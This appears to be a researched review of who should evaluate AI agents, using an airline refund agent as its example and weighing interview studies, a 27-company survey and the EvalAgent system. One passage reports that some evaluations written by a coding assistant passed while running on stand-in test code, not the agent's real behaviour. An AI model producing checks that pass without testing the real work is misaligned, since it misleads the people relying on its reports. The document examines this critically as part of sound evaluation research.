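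Some companies had responded by assigning specialists. One had a research team that helped product teams build benchmarks, and another had data scientists who ran evaluations after every deployment. Elsewhere, jobs were merging. Engineers worked on parts of a product that colleagues used to handle, product managers built demonstrations before writing requirements, and one interviewee did everything from training the model to designing the screens.

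As engineers produced code faster, they also understood less of it. One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that "People have started to give up" reading them. An airline whose engineers have never read their own harness will struggle to trace a failed refund through it.

Interviewees also described agents that behaved differently after the provider updated the model, even though the team had not changed its code, prompts or tools. The researchers call this "change nothing, change everything". An update could make the agent worse, or make the team's workarounds for the old model's weaknesses unnecessary.

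The researchers then surveyed 80 people about their findings, and between 71% and 95% agreed with each of the main changes. Agreeing with a survey statement is weak evidence that it describes one's own workplace. Fifty-five of the respondents came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, though they had to describe an agent they had built. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies. The researchers left their nine findings about developers' skills out of the paper to save space.

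For an airline, the main limitation may be the type of agent. People who build coding agents are programmers, so they already know a great deal about the work the agent does, and one person can sensibly act as builder, tester and expert user. The airline's engineers have probably never processed a refund, so they may need someone else to be the expert user.

The survey in *AlphaEval* covers a wider range of products. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Lu and colleagues questioned 27 companies that make AI products.

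| Finding | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence that a model or prompt update improves the product | 17 | 63.0% |
| No explicit criteria for evaluation | 7 | 25.9% |
| Developers test as a side task | 19 | 70.4% |
| Dedicated testers | 5 | 18.5% |
| Structured test data with automated evaluation | 3 | 11.1% |

Another two companies had no confidence in their updates. These figures fit Pan and colleagues' finding that many teams rely on people to check outputs, but the sample is small and far from random. All 27 companies were connected to one start-up accelerator, which had invited 50. Sampling error alone gives the 63% a range of about 44% to 78%. Eight companies were still at the concept or pilot stage, when a lack of dedicated testers is unsurprising.

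The survey also doesn't show that a shortage of expertise caused the low confidence. A single answer in the results combines low confidence with a lack of reliable evaluation, so a company that had good tests but still felt unsure would have found it hard to answer accurately. The survey didn't measure whether companies with dedicated testers released better products.

### Can an agent do the evaluating?

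A company might hope to get evaluation expertise from an AI system. The study by Zhou and colleagues, from Amazon's cloud computing business, is the best case for this. Their system, EvalAgent, reads another agent's code and records of its runs, chooses what to measure, writes the evaluation program and reports the results. It took about four minutes per evaluation. Three human experts compared its evaluations of 20 agents with those of a coding assistant that planned its evaluations but had no special instructions. They preferred EvalAgent in 79.5% of comparisons and the coding assistant in 10%, and judged the rest ties.

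The rise from 17.5% to 65% in the share of evaluations that worked the first time overstates EvalAgent's advantage, because the 17.5% comes from a model that had to write everything from one prompt, without tools. Assistants with tools and access to the records of earlier runs reached 30% or 35%.

For an assistant that read only the agent's code, 24 of 40 evaluations (60%) passed this measure, compared with 26 for EvalAgent. The researchers say some of those 24 ran on stand-in test code rather than the agent's real behaviour. If an evaluation can pass without examining what the agent did, passing is weak evidence of quality.

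About a third of EvalAgent's evaluations still needed debugging by hand. This may be the easiest problem to solve, because nine of the 14 failures came from a single software setting. The researchers estimate that fixing it would raise the success rate to 87.5%. All the experiments used Claude models from 2025, and newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

The knowledge that went into the system would be harder to replace. EvalAgent worked better largely because people had already written down how to evaluate an agent. Without current software documentation, its success rate fell to 20%. With both the written instructions and the documentation, it used simple keyword counts in 20% of its evaluations, compared with 75% for the assistant that planned without them.

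The study therefore gives decent evidence that a few experts can write general evaluation methods for many teams to reuse. According to an LLM judge, EvalAgent's advantage over the planning assistant was greatest when the user asked only for an evaluation, and smaller when the user said what to check. General methods can suggest that a refund agent should verify customers, but they can't supply knowledge of a particular business, such as an airline's unwritten practice for a passenger whose father has died.

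The study also measured whether evaluations ran and which ones people preferred, but not how many faults they caught. An airline could measure this by planting 30 faults in copies of its agent and asking EvalAgent to evaluate each copy. Someone who understood refunds would have to choose the faults, such as a skipped identity check or an outdated fare rule. If EvalAgent caught 27, the airline could reasonably give it much of the routine evaluation work, but if it caught 12, a well-written report would be dangerous because readers would assume the evaluation was complete.

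### One engineer, a mixed team or an outsider

Alenezi argues for a single broad role, the "agentic engineer", who knows ordinary software engineering as well as language models, evaluation and security. He thinks the scarce skill is the judgement to write a specification precise enough for an agent to follow and to notice when an answer is plausible but wrong. One good reason to have such a person is that a failure may start in the model, the harness or a tool, and three specialists could each conclude that the fault lies elsewhere. But Alenezi's work is a position paper, and he describes his comparison of the new role with the old one as an untested way of organising ideas.

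Even a skilled engineer can't easily notice a wrong refund without knowing the fare rules. An engineer who writes both the agent and its tests may also make the same mistake in both. If the engineer wrongly thinks a cancellation fee applies to children, the agent will deduct the fee and the answer key will list the reduced refund as correct.

A mixed team can find more gaps even if its members are individually less thorough. Suppose a draft specification has 20 gaps and an engineer finds 10 of them. A second engineer with similar training also finds 10, but 8 are the same, so together they find 12. A clerk finds only 8, but the first engineer missed 6 of those, so the two of them find 16. A mixed team does spend more time in meetings and explaining terms, and it may need a specialist for only a few days.

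An independent validator is someone in the company who didn't build the agent and doesn't report to the manager who wants to release it. This person can keep a set of test cases hidden from the team, deliberately introduce faults and recommend against release. Even an independent validator will miss what the team's specification leaves out if they read nothing else, so the job has to include talking to clerks and customers.

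An outside assessor has less to lose by giving bad news and may have seen similar agents fail elsewhere. But outsiders usually see less of the system, and the company may control what they publish. METR had both problems when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. Before the work begins, the airline should settle an assessor's access to live records and right to report to the board.

None of the studies by Lyu, Lu, Zhou and their colleagues compares mixed teams with other teams, so they provide no evidence that mixed teams build safer agents. The argument for mixed teams is that different people are likely to notice different errors. One good engineer with a helpful clerk might do as well as nine specialists. Researchers could test this by giving different kinds of teams the same faulty agent and budget, then counting the faults each team finds and the correct refunds its fixes block.

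Until someone does that, the airline could start small. An engineer could lead the work with an experienced clerk who has time set aside from the first day. A security specialist could spend a few days attacking the agent, a human factors specialist could spend a few days testing the clerks' screen, and a lawyer could review what the logs contain. A person outside the team should run the hidden cases before the agent may pay anyone without a clerk's approval. If the airline can afford only one person besides the engineer, it should probably choose the clerk, because a consultant can teach the team statistics but can't know how this airline treats its customers.
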